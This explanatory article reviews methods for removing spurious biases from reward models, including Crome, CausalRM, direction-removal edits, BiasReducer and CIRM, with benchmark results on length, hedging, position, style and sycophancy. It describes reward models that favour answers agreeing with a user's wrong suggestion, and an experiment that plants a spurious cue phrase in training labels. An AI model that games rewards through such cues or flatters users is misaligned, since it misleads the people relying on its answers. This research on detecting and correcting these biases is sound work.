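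Crome adds both quality pairs and ties. For a quality pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one listed attribute, changing as little else as possible. For a tie, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so neither should be preferred, but they still differ in length, tone and format. Finally, the researchers keep only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model labels incorrectly or with low confidence.

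Crome adds artificial comparisons to a reward model's training data. Adding them to UltraFeedback raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions, and RRM did better on the difficult chat questions.

Some of these gains may not come from ignoring irrelevant criteria, because the quality pairs also pass on what a stronger model knows about good answers, which would help on any benchmark. A better test is reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's examples in ways that shouldn't change the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. The results below are from a version of the experiment that used the open model Gemma 3 27B to write the pairs.

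| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome had the highest accuracy on both, but it still lost 17 points from changes that should have made no difference, about as many as RRM lost.

The ties may be partly responsible, because they train the reward model on an unusual case in which both answers are off topic. Suppose a cat story and a dog story become tied answers to a question about tax returns. The reward model learns to ignore the animal in that case, but its scores also depend on the question, so it could still favour cats when someone asks for a story about a pet.

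Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. In one design, the language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's substance while keeping the losing answer's style. This version did best on reWordBench, while ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. All the versions with ties beat training on quality pairs alone. However, the rewritten answer may not be as good as the winner, or may be better, and the tie label would then be wrong.

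The researchers prove, for an idealised case, that the error from training on quality pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The researchers acknowledge that real edits break the second assumption, since making an answer clearer often makes it longer too. They use the ties to counteract this.

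### A split learned from the labels

CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs no list of attributes at all. It takes h, the internal list of numbers that an ordinary reward model would score, converts it into two shorter lists, c and n, and computes the score from c alone. The aim is for c to hold what matters and for n to hold everything else, such as length or style. Four pressures during training shape the split:

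- The score computed from c has to predict the preference labels.
- Penalties on both lists limit how much information they carry.
- A decoder has to rebuild h from c and n together, so whatever c leaves out has to go into n.
- A second output layer, the adversary, tries to predict the labels from n, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

The last of these uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the network that produces n. That network is therefore trained to remove whatever would help the adversary.

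The method in effect treats an attribute as irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the labels, which is a problem when the labels are biased. If an AI judge favors stories with cats, the presence of a cat helps predict its choices, so training favors putting that information in c and keeping it out of n. The method is better suited to weak coincidental correlations, which the limit on c may exclude because they add little to the predictions.

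Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in a set of dialogue labels. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the winner about 94% of the time. They then tested reward models trained on these labels on pairs in which the phrase appeared at random. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's small loss is surprising because its training objective gives no obvious reason to discard such a useful cue, so it isn't clear whether the result would hold for other planted criteria.

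On ordinary data, accuracy rose modestly, from 67.9% to 70.1% on mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue. A policy trained on CausalRM's scores also solved more mathematics problems. CausalRM gave short and long mathematical answers nearly the same average score, whereas the other reward models tended to give long ones lower scores.

### Removing a direction from a finished model

Retraining takes new data and computing time, and a developer may not have the original labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to edit a reward model that someone else has trained, without retraining it. The developer has to name the attribute the model should ignore and provide answers with and without it.

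This edit also works on h, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each attribute, the researchers calculate a difference-of-means direction:

p = average h with the attribute − average h without it, rescaled to length 1.

They then remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

edited h = h − α (p · h) p.

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along p. With α = 1, the edit removes that component completely, and with α = 0.5 it removes half. Most reward models compute the score as w · h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. For these models, the edit has the same effect as replacing w with

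w − α (w · p) p.

So the edit amounts to a small, permanent change in the output layer.

A made-up case shows why the choice of examples matters. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for humour and one for whether the story has a cat, and w is (1, 0.2), so a cat adds 0.2 points to the score. If the examples differ only in the animal, p is (0, 1) and the edited weights are (1, 0), which is what the developer wants. But if the cat stories in the examples were also somewhat funnier, p might be (0.6, 0.8), and the edited weights would be about (0.54, −0.41). The weight on humour would fall by nearly half, and a cat would lower the score by about twice as much as it used to raise it.

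### Wrong answers that beat long or hedged ones

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. Three of the recent models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

To test for length, they used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem they had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a rewrite of the correct one that averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

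| Reward model | Short correct solution, before → after edit | Long correct solution, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy came from choosing the longer text, and the edit removed that advantage. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a wrong solution to a long correct one. The edit recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of them but made no clear difference for Skywork-Llama-8B. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long solutions, so before the edit the newer models may have penalized these solutions partly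 for mistakes or padding that model introduced.

For uncertainty, the researchers compared "The answer is" followed by an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the same answer. They think a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one, so they don't treat hedging as completely irrelevant.

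The reward models didn't follow this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four question sets. On one of these sets, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. After the edit, it did so 68.1% of the time, and hedging lowered no model's average accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

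Hedging still affected the reward models' scores after the direction was removed. A model that could identify the right answer still usually scored it higher without the hedge, while one that couldn't usually scored the hedged version higher. This suggests that the edit removed a general penalty for hedging but kept some information about whether the hedge was warranted.

Removing a direction completely can worsen a reward model's calibration. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label the reward model preferred correlated with whether it had chosen correctly. With complete removal (α = 1), the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated to begin with. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 0.5 left the correlation unchanged.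 The right strength depends on how much of the model's reliance on an attribute is justified, which a developer can't tell from the direction alone.

Position bias was harder to correct. The researchers moved the correct choice between A, B, C and D and measured how much accuracy varied on one set. The edit reduced the standard deviation from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but left it at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

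Combining the edits for length, position and uncertainty lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benefits in ordinary use were also small. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and essentially all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For the four newer models, the scores of those solutions hardly correlated with length even before the edit. The strong penalty in the earlier test seems to apply mainly to solutions much longer than a model would normally write.

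### Agreement and style

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward models had answered correctly without a suggestion, the models chose the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, this reduced how often the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, the model accepted wrong suggestions more often than before.

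Agreeing with the user is right when the user is right. An edit that lowers the score for agreement in every answer therefore penalizes agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. To penalize only agreement with wrong suggestions, the reward model has to be able to identify the correct answer, and its score has to depend more on that answer than on the user's suggestion.

As a further check, Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each attribute in h. The classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they removed one direction, most of these scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.66, though Skywork-Qwen-0.6B stayed at 0.77. The classifiers for sycophancy, which had to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one, scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before the removal.

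Fein and colleagues also think a reward model's sensitivity to the style of particular language models is hard to remove with this kind of edit. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

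The evidence on style is weaker than that on sycophancy because it comes from classifiers rather than an attempted edit. The classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.85 at first, so a single direction doesn't fully capture style. But after one removal, four of the five were close to guessing, so an edit might remove part of the sensitivity. It is also unclear how much of this sensitivity is a bias, since answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better on average.

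### Is length irrelevant at all?

All these methods require a decision about how to treat length, and it is difficult to find one that works for every request. Extra words may make an answer more complete or merely pad it, and word count alone does not distinguish the two.

People also disagree about when an answer is too long. The agreement rate published in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* implies that, among pairs with a majority choice, all three human judges chose the same answer in only about 16% of the comparisons between short and long answers, versus about 57% of those testing vagueness. If readers disagree this much, no single bonus or penalty for length can match all their preferences.

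Developers curated the newer reward models' training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. In the GSM8K test, lengthening correct solutions lowered these models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. A mild preference for the shorter of two correct solutions would be reasonable, since most people in the other study also preferred the shorter version, but scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one is a fault.

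The same reward models can look biased towards longer answers on another measure. Their scores correlated positively with length across the answers in RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. This can happen because those answers also differ in content, and the longer ones may often be more complete. A developer who saw only this correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises long correct answers.

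Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested two corrections for length in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The simpler one subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an answer that is 1,000 characters longer than another must score a full point higher before the penalty to tie with it. The penalty is the same whether the user wanted a joke or a legal guide. The other correction estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect.

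They tried both on RM-Bench, a benchmark with an "Easy" part, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a "Hard" part, where the worse answer does. The results below are for FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

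Removing the estimated effect did not change overall accuracy but reversed the bias. FsfairX had been about 39 points more accurate when the more elaborate answer was better, and afterward it was about 20 points more accurate when the plainer answer was better. The per-character penalty was milder and raised overall accuracy, though it lowered accuracy on the Easy part.

Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal with the second correction. Across all answers to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model usually has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the three Skywork models, this same-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative. Some prompts need longer answers than others, so a correction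 that works across all prompts can still be wrong for answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues therefore ask only that length make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same, not that the reward model ignore length altogether. Under this standard, a correct answer doesn't score lower for being long. The standard is workable for mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. For a travel guide or an essay, a developer would first have to decide whether the extra text adds anything.

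### Choosing edits for each dataset

If an attribute matters for some requests and not for others, it makes sense to vary the edit. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) prepares a set of edits and chooses among them for each new dataset. The developer names the attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji.

Each edit changes the output weights w by the same formula as in *One Bias After Another*, but with its own direction and strength. The direction follows whatever varies with the attribute in a large set of answers. This could include some real quality, as in the example of the funnier cat stories, so the researchers limit each edit's strength so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs doesn't fall too far. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each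 edit would change the scores, then combines the edits for the top few.

The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three benchmarks where superficial features tend to mislead.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with an RRM-based method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

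Policies trained with an edited reward model also wrote shorter, less sycophantic answers of similar or better quality, according to an AI judge.

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, only raised accuracy to about chance. These benchmarks also favour strong corrections. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, a reward model that penalised every elaborate answer would score very well, as the reversed version of FsfairX did.

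The method also selects edits without information about which answers are better. It can detect that scores depend heavily on formatting, but not whether they should depend on it. On a set of how-to questions, where numbered steps help the reader, it might remove a preference for them that was mostly justified.

CIRM, which Shinoda and colleagues proposed in April 2026, makes smaller changes deeper in the network. It covers five features that a program can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. The researchers used 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each count. Most were in the early layers. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM holds these neurons at their median values, so they no longer respond to the feature.

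CIRM changed benchmark accuracy only slightly. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, it fixed 1.7% of the neurons. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on the Hard part of RM-Bench and fell from 86.7% to 86.2% on the Easy part. In FsfairX, it fixed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and accuracy on the Hard part fell slightly. CIRM avoided the large losses that the length corrections caused, but it removed much less of the bias.

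Shinoda and colleagues then used the edited reward models to label answers for training two language models. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval improved by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and language model. Editing GRM reduced the share of labels that favoured the longer answer from 54.9% to 51.7%, which may explain part of the improvement. Editing FsfairX left that share at about 63% and made the labels favour bold text and exclamation marks slightly more, so the improvement there must have another cause.
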